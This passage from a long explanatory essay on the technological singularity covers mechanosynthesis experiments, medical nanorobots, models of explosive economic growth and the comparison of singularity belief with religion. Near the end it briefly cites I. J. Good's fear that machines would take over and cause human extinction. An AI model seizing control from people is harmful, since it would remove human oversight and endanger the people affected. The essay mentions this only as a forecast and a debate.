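Congress had meanwhile asked the US National Research Council whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure, could be used in manufacturing. The council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that it could be used to make materials and fairly simple devices. Simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, however, so beyond some level of complexity almost every product would be faulty.

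The committee also accepted that Drexler's arguments for his factories used established science, but found that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted". The structures might be easy to make with the right tools, but those tools did not exist. The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and to studies of space elevators. Rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's study, but nobody has built a space elevator.

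The committee also calculated that chipmakers would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years if they kept halving their smallest features every five years. At that pace, wires would have shrunk from 90 nanometres wide in 2006 to less than 6 in 2026. The narrowest wires in today's most advanced chips are about 10 nanometres wide.

### Moving atoms and making bonds

In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported spelling their company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface. They dragged the atoms into place with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally maps a surface by measuring a tiny electric current. The work took about 22 hours at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Xenon barely sticks to nickel, so the pattern could not have survived at room temperature.

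An assembler has to make strong bonds by mechanical force, a process called mechanosynthesis. In 2003, researchers in Osaka pressed a microscope tip against a silicon surface to remove a single atom and put another in its place. They could not control the arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip, which made such results hard to repeat.

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has found a way around this problem. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes a method that swaps the roles of tip and surface. Tall, identical molecules standing on a silicon wafer act as the tips, and the workpiece is a flat silicon surface above them. In 27 of 28 trials, one of these molecules removed a chosen hydrogen atom from the workpiece with no voltage applied.

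The same kind of molecule can also add atoms. It carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The researchers remove the iodine with a voltage, then bring the workpiece into contact with the carbon, which bonds to the workpiece's silicon. When they pull the workpiece away, the carbon pair comes off the molecule and stays on the workpiece. They then move to a fresh molecule for the next pair.

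*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports placing a first carbon pair in 93% of attempts and a second beside it in 97%. The team lengthened one pair into a four-carbon chain in 92% of attempts and the other in 84%. If the steps are independent, about 70% of attempts at the whole sequence would succeed. The largest pattern they made was an X with 18 carbon atoms.

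These experiments took place in a vacuum on dry silicon, so they refute the claim that such controlled chemistry requires a liquid. But they also partly support Smalley. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) found that on bare silicon the same molecule donated its carbon in only 54% of attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then replaced the molecule's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs. The new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin. Choosing better ingredients worked, as Drexler had predicted, but very few reliable reactions are known so far.

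CBN wants to sell the technology, has applied for patents and treats its data as intellectual property. The researchers identify their products mainly by comparing microscope images with simulations, so the results would be much more convincing if an independent group repeated the work.

### How far this is from an assembler

Researchers also build machines from DNA by designing strands that fold into a chosen shape. In 2018 a team in Munich used an electric field to swing a 25-nanometre DNA arm within milliseconds. In 2023 another team reported DNA devices that join parts into copies of themselves, but people had to supply ready-made parts and control the temperature and light. DNA machines are soft and work in salty water. They position their cargo to within a few nanometres at best, whereas a typical carbon bond is about 0.15 nanometres long.

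Drug-carrying nanoparticles are much simpler than the proposed nanorobots. The Covid vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna delivered RNA in fatty particles about 100 nanometres wide, which have no motors, arms or computers.

| Technology | Size | Speed | Errors | What an assembler would also need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon atoms moved on nickel | 35-atom pattern | About 22 hours | Operators could move a misplaced atom again | Strong bonds |
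| Carbon pairs bonded to silicon | 18-atom pattern | Slow: one scan after every approach | 3–16% of steps | Solid objects, more kinds of reaction, copying |
| Silicon atoms removed | About 10 atoms | Slow: repeated scans | None in 163 attempts | A way to add atoms as reliably |
| DNA structures and arms | 25 nm arm | Milliseconds per swing | 5–52% of strands missing, depending on position, in one test structure | Stiffness, strong bonds, finer positioning |
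| Drug-carrying nanoparticles | About 100 nm | Drift with the blood | Over 99% miss the tumour in a typical animal study | Arms, programmed control, copying |
| Ribosome, for comparison | 20–25 nm | 15–20 amino acids a second in bacteria | About 1 in 1,000 to 10,000 | Products other than protein chains |

The first three rows list the sizes of the products. The machine that makes them is a laboratory microscope in a refrigerated vacuum chamber, and each molecular tool works only once.

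The gap in error rate is even bigger. At 97% success per step, a ten-step structure comes out flawless 74% of the time and a 100-step structure 5% of the time. Building a respirocyte two atoms at a time would take nine billion steps, so an even chance of a flawless one would require an error rate no higher than about one in 13 billion. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%. A design that tolerated some faults, or a machine that repaired them, would allow a higher error rate. Blue and colleagues did correct one mistake by removing a stray silicon atom.

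Speed matters just as much. A single respirocyte would take 285 years to build at one step a second, but two and a half hours at Drexler's million steps a second.

### Robots in the body

Kurzweil expected robots to scan the brain from inside during the 2020s, and he now expects them to overcome most disease and ageing in the 2030s. With three years of the decade left, there is no brain-scanning robot to test. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that the gaps between brain cells are too small for one. They are typically about 40 nanometres wide, while a red blood cell is about 7,000 nanometres across. A robot as big as a red blood cell would have to stay in the blood vessels, often many micrometres from the synapses it was supposed to map.

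Animal tests have used much simpler devices. In 2018 Chinese and American researchers injected mice with DNA tubes that opened at tumours and released a protein that clots blood. Median survival in mice with melanoma rose from 20.5 to 45 days. The tubes could recognize a target but relied on blood flow to reach it. In 2024 a team in Barcelona used particles that propel themselves by breaking down urea in urine. A single dose carrying radioactive iodine shrank bladder tumours in mice by about 90%. In November 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich reported using magnets outside the body to steer magnetic drug capsules, each about the size of a grain of sand, through blood vessels in pigs.

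A month later, teams at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan announced swimming robots with onboard sensors and computers. Each robot measures roughly 0.2 by 0.3 by 0.05 millimetres, which makes it far too wide for a capillary and more than 30,000 times the volume of a red blood cell. The robots run on light, which would be hard to supply deep inside the body. Doctors routinely use nanoparticles, but no published trial has put a programmable robot the size of a blood cell into a person.

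### What a superintelligence could speed up

Chan and colleagues include large-scale atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that an intelligence explosion could bring forward by years or decades. They also warn that regulation, experiments and supply chains for special materials might keep even superhuman AI from speeding up technology much.

A superintelligence would probably help most with design. It could search through far more molecular tools than chemists can, simulate their reactions, and write and compare thousands of plans for building a nanofactory. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group working towards Drexler's goal, says the first known attempt to describe a complete experimental route appeared in 2025, 33 years after *Nanosystems*.

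Designs still need testing. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond they wanted to break was slightly stronger than the one they wanted to keep, at 5.200 against 5.139 electronvolts. Taken at face value, this implies that the carbon should usually have stayed on the tool, yet the transfer worked in most attempts. The calculation used small stand-in molecules. A superintelligence could surely make better predictions, but it would still need experiments to find out which ones were reliable.

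Toolmaking is harder to speed up than design, because the first assembler has to be made with tools that are not assemblers. Suppose people would need ten years to design it and another thirty for experiments and toolmaking. If AI made the design instant, the project would still take thirty years, as Amdahl's law implies. If AI also made the rest five times as fast, by running many microscopes at once and choosing better experiments, the project would take six years. Once a machine could copy itself, the shortage of tools would end quickly, but medical robots would still have to go through trials in people.

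All of this assumes that a general-purpose assembler is possible. If chemistry keeps Smalley's list short, a superintelligence would only discover that sooner. It might then turn to proteins, which Drexler suggested as a starting point in 1981 and which AI already helps scientists design. Protein machines could perhaps repair tissue, but they would be soft and work mostly in water, making them poorly suited to building a diamond respirocyte.

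## Explosive economic growth and material abundance

Proponents of the singularity also promise that machines will make people enormously richer. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in 2.6 years and grow about 700-fold in 25 years.

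*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, quotes Elon Musk as expecting "double-digit" growth within 12 to 18 months and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years. Kurzweil made a milder claim in 2001, that the American economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year and that its long-term growth rate would keep rising. Between 2002 and 2024, growth passed 3.5% only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic.

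### Hanson's growth modes

In 1500, when output took centuries to double, growth of 3% a year would have sounded as absurd as 30% does now. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted 54 estimates of world output, covering two million years, with a series of exponential phases that he calls growth modes. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier phase.

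| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140-fold |

If the next mode were faster by one of the same three factors, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote of a doubling time measured in days. He thought the new mode might appear within a century, and suggested that computers could cause it by replacing most human labour.

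Three speed-ups are a very small sample, and one of them compares brain size with economic output. Even if the next speed-up came from the same distribution as the last three, it would have a 50% chance of falling outside their range, because the newest of four random draws is the highest or lowest half the time. The predicted doubling time also depends on the formula. Hanson's other model, which adds four exponentials, fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It gave a next doubling time between 0.05 and 4 years.

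The model has predicted timing poorly. If the industrial mode had multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. The model also predicted that output would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, during a slow transition to the industrial mode's 6.3-year doubling time, but output only doubled.

Roodman (2020) fitted a hyperbolic curve to historical data on world output in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. His model lets the growth rate rise with the size of the economy and allows for random shocks such as epidemics. In his preferred fit, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half, and the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. He doesn't expect infinite output, but he thinks the result shows that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady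 growth suggest and could collapse as well as explode.

Like the population equation, Roodman's curve fits recent history poorly. World output has more than quadrupled since 1970, which the curve implies should have more than doubled the growth rate, but the rate fell. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* argued that slow periods tend to persist, which Roodman's model leaves out, and that accounting for this would delay the date by at least 20 to 40 years.

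Philippon (2023) found in *Additive Growth* that productivity rises by roughly equal steps rather than exponentially, so its percentage growth rate falls over time. The steps became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which are not the dates of Hanson's transitions. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found in *Is Growth Additive?* that equal steps also match professional forecasts better than exponential growth does. Because economists agree so little about how many transitions there have been, an argument for another one has to identify what would cause it.

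### How automation could make growth feed itself

A standard textbook formula relates output, Y, to technology, A, capital such as machines and buildings, K, and labour, L:

Y = A · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

An economy can turn part of its output into more machines, but it cannot manufacture workers. If it doubles the machines alone, output rises by only 26%. If machines could do all the work, the formula would become:

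Y = A · K

Doubling the machines would then double output, which could pay for more machines. Output would grow at a rate of s·A − d, where s is the share of output that people reinvest, A is the yearly output per unit of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose that $3 of capital produces $1 of output a year, people reinvest a quarter of output, and 5% of capital wears out. Output then grows by 3.3% a year, much as it does now, so automating production would not by itself cause explosive growth.

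Growth explodes if technology improves as well. The same economy would grow by 11.7% a year if machines were twice as productive, and by 28% if they were four times as productive. If machines also did the research, higher output would fund more research, which would make the machines more productive still. Kremer's account of population growth describes the same process with people instead of machines, and both accounts fail if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

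In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus (2021) shows that growth can accelerate even without faster research. He assumes that machines improve at a constant rate and can easily replace workers. In a simulation in a 2017 draft of the paper, machines improve by 10% a year, and the growth rate of output exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. He uses an aircraft to illustrate the difference between helping workers and replacing them. Going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite.

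In Nordhaus's model the growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which output itself becomes infinite in a finite time. This requires both data and machines. Production generates data, data make machines more productive, and the extra output is invested in more machines.

### Why slow tasks could come to dominate

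In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones describe the main mechanism that could prevent explosive growth. They built on William Baumol's observation from the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece as it did when the music was new. Musicians' wages must still keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Similarly, tasks that AI cannot speed up would take a growing share of the economy's spending, and their slow progress would hold back total growth.

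Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and now employs less than 2%. As food became cheaper, people bought more of it, but not nearly enough to keep farming's share of the economy from falling sharply, so advances in farming now add very little to growth.

The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, the same kind of number that measures how well AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Suppose people spend half their money on machine-made goods and half on services from human workers, and machines then become 1,000 times as productive while the workers' productivity stays the same.

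| Elasticity of substitution | How much richer people become | Share of spending on machine-made goods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 times | 3% |
| 1 | 32 times | 50% |
| 2 | 500 times | 99.9% |

A further thousandfold improvement in machines would make people only about 6% richer if the elasticity is 0.5, but almost a thousand times richer if it is 2.

Nordhaus tested which case is closer to reality using 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, so the elasticity was below 1. This shift slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. The share spent on information technology as a group, however, grew as its prices fell.

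Aghion and his co-authors do not rule out explosive growth. Growth can continue at a steady pace if machines keep taking over new tasks. If machines eventually take over every task, there will be no tasks left where productivity rises slowly and holds back growth.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus proposed six signs that an economy is approaching the accelerating phase of his model and looked for them in American data up to about 2015. Two were weakly positive. He calculated that if those two trends continued, growth might pass 20% a year in a century or more.

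The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since built a tracker, *Tracking the economic singularity*, based on his work. The 1 July 2026 edition keeps three of his tests and adds others.

| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
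| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive; 80% by about 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, as the ratio could move either way |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Positive; over 100 years | One strong and two mild indicators |
| Official figures are hiding productivity growth | Negative | Dropped as too hard to measure |

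Of Stanford's 12 indicators, two count as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. The researchers see "no decisive evidence". Growth in output, labour productivity and total energy use is close to normal, while electricity generation has picked up slightly. Real interest rates are somewhat high, which could be because people expect much higher incomes and so have less reason to save, but heavy government borrowing could also explain it.

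An indicator counts as at least mild evidence if it lands in the top fifth of a simulated range, so two or three of the 12 would land there by chance. Six did, but several of them overlap. Both strong indicators continue trends that began long before modern AI, and such trends count as evidence because the method's baseline stays flat after 2010.

Nordhaus's dates are weak for a different reason. He extended capital's share of income in a straight line, at about half a percentage point a year, although the rise accelerates in his own model. His tests are also designed to detect machines gradually replacing workers throughout the economy. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that innovation never speeds up in Nordhaus's model. If AI first sped up research inside a few companies, the figures he tests might look normal until quite late.

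### What divides the forecasts

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reviews about a dozen arguments for and against explosive growth, which they define as growth about ten times faster than in today's richest economies. They think explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not. They object mainly that many sceptics name an obstacle, such as physical limits, without calculating how much growth it would still allow. They also warn against trusting their own estimate, because they apply economic models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

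Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reaches a far lower figure, a total productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years. He estimated that AI would profitably take over or assist with tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy in that time and cut their cost by about 14%, and he multiplied the two.

These forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because Acemoglu's covers ten years and uses experiments with the AI tools of the early 2020s, while Erdil and Besiroglu consider machines that can do most valuable work at some point this century. The share of tasks affected could be far higher than Acemoglu's 4.6% without making growth explosive. If AI cut the cost of half of all tasks by 14%, the same method would give a productivity gain of 7% over the ten years.

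Charles Jones takes the possibility of near-total automation more seriously. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti model an economy in which machines gradually take over both production and research. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise be, and 19% higher by 2060. The gains stay small because they assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1, so the remaining human tasks act as weak links.

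The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether there will still be essential tasks that machines cannot do. If there are, and other tasks are poor substitutes for them, Jones is right that growth will rise slowly. If AI and robots can do everything, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks hardly matters. Past data cannot settle this, because no economy has ever run without human labour.

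### Productivity since 1970

The economist Robert Gordon thinks the period of fastest economic growth is already over. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine changed life in ways that can't be repeated. By his figures, the productivity of labour and capital combined grew by about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970, and about a third as fast from 1970 to 2014. Computers sped up productivity growth between 1994 and 2004, but the effect faded.

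The slowdown Gordon documents is a problem for Kurzweil, because computing power grew enormously during it. Kurzweil answers that official statistics miss the value of free digital services. He cites an estimate that in 2020 Americans spent time on Facebook worth $287 billion at the minimum wage. But people also enjoyed the television and conversations that Facebook replaced, so the gain is smaller. Even if the gain from all social media had built up over fifteen years to $1 trillion a year, it would have added only about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. Nordhaus also examined industries that use computers, where better technology should have raised measured output, and found no broad improvement up to 2014.

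Erik Brynjolfsson, who leads the Stanford lab, estimated in February 2026 that American labour productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, almost double its average over the previous decade. He thinks AI is following a J-curve, in which companies first spend heavily on reorganizing their work and see the benefits later. According to Fortune, Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" and that there might or might not be a J-curve. In July Fortune reported that Brynjolfsson thought economists were "flying blind" because they lacked timely data on AI's effects.

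Even if AI caused all of the improvement, 2.7% is only about the pace of the 1950s and 1960s. One good year is also weak evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly growth since late 2020. Under that model, a quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would be far outside the normal range, but a quarter at 5% would not.

Surveys of companies show AI spreading faster than its benefits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of the companies surveyed reported any effect on operating profit, little changed from the year before.

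AI should help most in software, but the same gap appears there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Besides writing the code, somebody has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and those steps have not sped up as much. The release count may miss some improvement, because releases can get better without becoming more frequent. But if the steps that AI speeds up less limit output even in software, such steps are likely to matter at least as much in construction or health care.

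### Why more output might not mean abundance for everyone

High total output does not guarantee that everybody has enough. The world already grows enough food to feed everyone, yet about 670 million people went hungry in 2024, mainly because they were poor or lived in war zones. Machines that greatly increased harvests would not automatically give those people money or end the wars.

Wages could rise or fall. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital eventually takes almost all income, but wages still grow by 200% a year in year 80, because output grows faster than labour's share of it shrinks. If output grew 700-fold while labour's share fell from 60% to 1%, total wages would still rise almost twelvefold. Such gains require people to remain useful in production. If a machine could do any job for a dollar an hour, no employer would need to pay a person more than that, and people without savings would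 depend on tax-funded support, gifts or a share in the machines.

Some things would stay scarce however much the machines produced. Molecular assemblers might make houses cheap to build, but they would not create more coastline. If every family became 700 times richer, the number of houses overlooking a particular beach would be the same, and families would bid up their price.

Energy is a less certain limit. Nordhaus points out that the energy needed for one calculation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since the 1940s computer ENIAC, and he thinks efficiency could in theory improve as fast as production grows. But computing is an unusually favourable example. Aluminium smelters already use only a little more than twice the minimum energy that chemistry requires, so even a perfect smelter would save about half. If the world's energy use grew by 30% a year along with output, after about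 33 years it would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. This limit would therefore stop explosive growth only after output had reached roughly 6,000 times today's level.

Free digital services are the one kind of abundance that billions of people already have. They cost almost nothing to copy, so a search engine can serve a poor student as well as a millionaire. But users can't pay rent with them, and governments can't tax them to fund pensions. If AI mainly added more such services, people could have unlimited entertainment and advice while housing and care remained as expensive as before.

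## Whether belief in the singularity is science or faith

Proponents of the singularity promise an end to death, disease and want, as several religions do. Critics have long argued that the singularity is a religious hope in technical language. The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow, who finds the idea interesting, wrote in his introduction to an interview with Kurzweil, *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, that he could not tell whether the singularity was a technical or a spiritual belief system.

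### Parallels with religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian belief about the end of the world in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). People felt alienated from the world as it was, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci finds the same elements in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil, who blame alienation on the body, which learns slowly, forgets and dies. They expect technology to create a new world in cyberspace, where people will live on as software.

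In *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012), the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compares Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, a Christian writer whose 1970 bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* suggested that the end times could come within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. Both men expect the change they predict to come within a generation, divide it into stages, and think that people can know the stages in advance.

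| Theme | Lindsey | Kurzweil | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coming break | Christ takes believers up from the Earth | The singularity, in 2045 | God acts in one account, people and machines in the other |
| Signs that it is near | Israel's founding and crises in the Middle East | Ever faster computers and better AI | Kurzweil's signs are supposed to cause the break |
| New bodies | Glorious bodies without pain or ageing | Bodies repaired by tiny robots, or virtual bodies | Engineers would have to build them |
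| Return of the dead | God raises all the dead for judgment | Software imitates dead people from their records | Only people who left records could return |
| A new universe | God takes the atoms apart and remakes them | Intelligence spreads through all matter | The laws of physics still apply |

Cole-Turner adds that Lindsey's God exists from the beginning, whereas Kurzweil's godlike intelligence appears only at the end.

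The political philosopher John Gray traces the hope behind the singularity to Russia's God-builders, revolutionaries who wanted science to abolish death and make humanity divine. *The Quest for Immortality* (Linster, 2011) reviews his book about them. After Lenin died, the committee in charge of his burial became the Immortalization Commission. The Daily Beast's *Human Quest for Immortality* (2011) quotes Gray as calling Kurzweil's ideas "a resurfacing of this dream". The anthropologist Beth Singler has found religious stories even in openly atheist communities that aim to perfect human reasoning.

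In the 2012 collection edited by Eden and colleagues, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot used terror management theory to explain the appeal of immortality through software. The theory holds that people cling to beliefs that ease their fear of death. It now looks weaker, because 21 laboratories have since tried to reproduce one of its best-known experiments and found little or no effect.

Proudfoot's stronger objection is that believers often assume godlike machines would want to bring back the dead. The physicist Frank Tipler, for example, expects a final intelligence to revive them because it loves them. Nothing in the argument for an intelligence explosion supports this assumption, since a machine could be far more intelligent than people without caring about them.

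IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* objects that believers predict these advances within a time "so conveniently short" that they can hope to benefit themselves. Kurzweil, who predicts the singularity for 2045, would be 97 that year. But Armstrong and Sotala looked for this pattern in a larger set of AI forecasts in 2012 and found no clear sign of it.

The science journalist John Horgan calls belief in the singularity a cult, but his main argument is about evidence. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, he compares Kurzweil's claims with the state of biology ten years after the first draft of the human genome. The genome had brought little medical benefit, and researchers kept finding further complexity in genes and brains. This objection does not depend on any resemblance between the singularity and religion. Horgan also argues that successful people's belief in the singularity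 is not evidence for it. He knows accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and their faith does not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible to him.

### The charge of believing without proof

In the 2012 collection, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued that believers in an intelligence explosion are fideists, people who believe on faith alone. They classed the singularity with miracles, as an event that is important, unseen and remote in time. They argued that a rational person needs either a proof or observations to believe in such an event, and that these believers had neither. In their view, the believers would still have been fideists even if the explosion eventually happened.

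They mainly attacked Chalmers's premise that human-level AI will come. They suggested that the human mind might perform computations that no ordinary computer can, in which case AI built on ordinary computers could never match a person. Since nobody has ruled this out, the premise is not certain.

That is true, but Chalmers's premises only need to be probable, not proved. In a reply printed with the paper, the singularity advocate Michael Anissimov asked what reason there was to think that brains exceed ordinary computers. Vinge replied that forecasters can seldom prove or decisively test claims about future technology, so they have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

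The complaint about missing observations was fairer in 2012 than it is now, because researchers have since estimated the returns to AI research and measured how much of that research AI systems do. Using those results to estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion does not require faith, though being certain that one will happen still goes beyond the evidence.

### Kurzweil's last epoch

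Kurzweil comes closest to religion when he describes the future of the universe. He divides its history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of people with technology, and the spread of intelligence through the cosmos. In the sixth, which follows the singularity, intelligence rearranges matter and energy into the best possible computers, turning "dumb" matter into what he calls "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) notes that Kurzweil describes this as the universe's awakening. He also calls it the universe's destiny, which sounds more like a purpose than a forecast.

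The speed of light would make this process extremely slow. Suppose that machines leave the Earth in every direction at almost the speed of light and use all the matter they reach. After t years they fill a sphere with a radius of about t light years, so its volume in cubic light years is:

V = (4/3)πt³

To double the volume, the machines have to increase the radius by 26%, because 1.26³ is about 2. The next doubling takes 26 years from year 100, 260 years from year 1,000, and 2,600 years from year 10,000. If matter is spread evenly, the supply of new material therefore doubles more and more slowly. Neither exponential nor hyperbolic growth could continue for long once the machines had made full use of nearby matter.

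Distance would also keep the universe from thinking as a single mind. A signal can cross the Earth in about 0.04 seconds, but needs around 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. Most galaxies are out of reach because the expansion of space is speeding up. Machines that left today could reach only galaxies now within about 16.5 billion light years, a region that makes up less than 5% of the volume of the observable universe.

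Kurzweil knew of the limit and speculated that a future intelligence might get around it, perhaps through wormholes, hypothetical shortcuts through space. Nobody has found evidence that this is possible. His sixth epoch, in which the whole universe awakens, therefore depends on new physics. A reader can reject it and still take an intelligence explosion on Earth seriously, because the explosion doesn't require new physics.

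### Replies to the comparison

A claim can resemble a religious belief and still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun in an extremely dense state, was a Catholic priest. Some physicists distrusted his idea partly because it reminded them of the biblical creation. Most physicists accepted it after 1965, when two radio astronomers reported detecting the radiation that such a beginning should have left.

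Proudfoot grants that her comparison does not refute the singularity, and Geraci leaves open whether the predictions are accurate. A reader of Linster's review pointed out that explanations based on motives can also be applied to sceptics. If believers hope for immortality because they cannot face death, sceptics may insist that death gives life meaning for the same reason, so the question has to be decided on the facts. Some religious people don't mind the comparison. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011) argues that the singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with religious views.

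Many people who expect an intelligence explosion also fear it. Good once said that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he later changed his mind. *The human era is ending* (Gray, 2023) quotes a 1998 autobiographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". Good thought people would be unable to stop the machines from taking over because of international competition.

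This fear is hard to reconcile with the theory that people believe in the singularity to comfort themselves. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with religion, because religious prophecies include disasters too. Lindsey expected a seven-year period of tribulation, ending in war and chaos, before Christ's return. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* applies the religious comparison to people who think superintelligence will destroy humanity.

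Good's change of mind also shows that salvation was never a conclusion of his argument for an intelligence explosion. He could give up his hope that an ultraintelligent machine would save humanity without changing any step of the argument.

Gray accepts part of the prediction. He calls James Barrat, who fears human extinction, "rigorously empirical" and agrees that AI threatens humanity, though he is tempted to see Barrat's fear and Kurzweil's hopes as "rival apocalyptic myths". But he rejects the idea that evolution leads to a single godlike mind, which he considers a relic of monotheism. He thinks AI systems might instead fight each other like Homer's gods.

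The comparison with religion still helps us judge how much the idea's popularity counts as evidence. If people who grew up with stories of heaven find the singularity attractive whether or not it is true, the number of believers is weak evidence for it. Geraci found a different relationship with robots in Japan, where Shinto priests took part in ceremonies to welcome them into factories. He also found that the hope of uploading minds does not affect the details of robotics research. When he visited Carnegie Mellon's robotics institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed such claims before.

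### Which claims evidence could refute

A belief is more scientific if evidence could count against it, and claims about the singularity differ widely in this respect. Some include a date and a measure, such as the 1960 population equation, which failed, and Kurzweil's bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029.

A forecast with a date still cannot be tested if its measure is vague. *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025) quotes a chapter heading in Kurzweil's latest book that promises longevity escape velocity to "Diligent People" by around 2030. Researchers could check this promise against death records if Kurzweil had defined diligence. Without a definition, he could say that anyone who died was not diligent enough.

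People can keep believing other claims however many predicted dates pass. Cole-Turner recalls that the first Christians expected all the dead to rise within a few decades. When this did not happen, later generations changed the timetable and kept the belief. People who predict that a singularity will come eventually could do the same. Kurzweil could also defend his law of accelerating returns this way, because it sets no deadline for one computing method to replace another. If progress stalled for ten years, he could say that the next method was merely late.

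Forecasters can avoid endless postponement by saying how their confidence is spread over time. Suppose somebody thinks there is an 80% chance of a singularity within the next hundred years, with every year equally likely, and a 20% chance that it will never happen. If fifty years pass without one, half of the 80% is gone, and the remaining chance is:

40 / (40 + 20) = 67%

After ninety years it is 8 / (8 + 20), or 29%. Anyone still 80% confident by then would need new evidence to justify it.

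Researchers can also test the mechanism without relying on a predicted date. If AI systems took over nearly all AI research and progress still did not speed up, that would be strong evidence against an intelligence explosion.

The hardest claims to test are descriptions of a future that is supposed to be unknowable. Vinge's comparison with a black hole implies that nobody can see past the singularity, yet Kurzweil describes what comes after it in detail, even the fate of matter in distant galaxies. Cole-Turner's article includes a similar example from the pastor Rick Warren, who wrote that human brains could not handle the wonder of heaven, then promised reunions with loved ones and enjoyable work. A believer who calls the future unknowable but also describes it can make promises and dismiss objections to them as limited human thinking.

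### Institutions and interests

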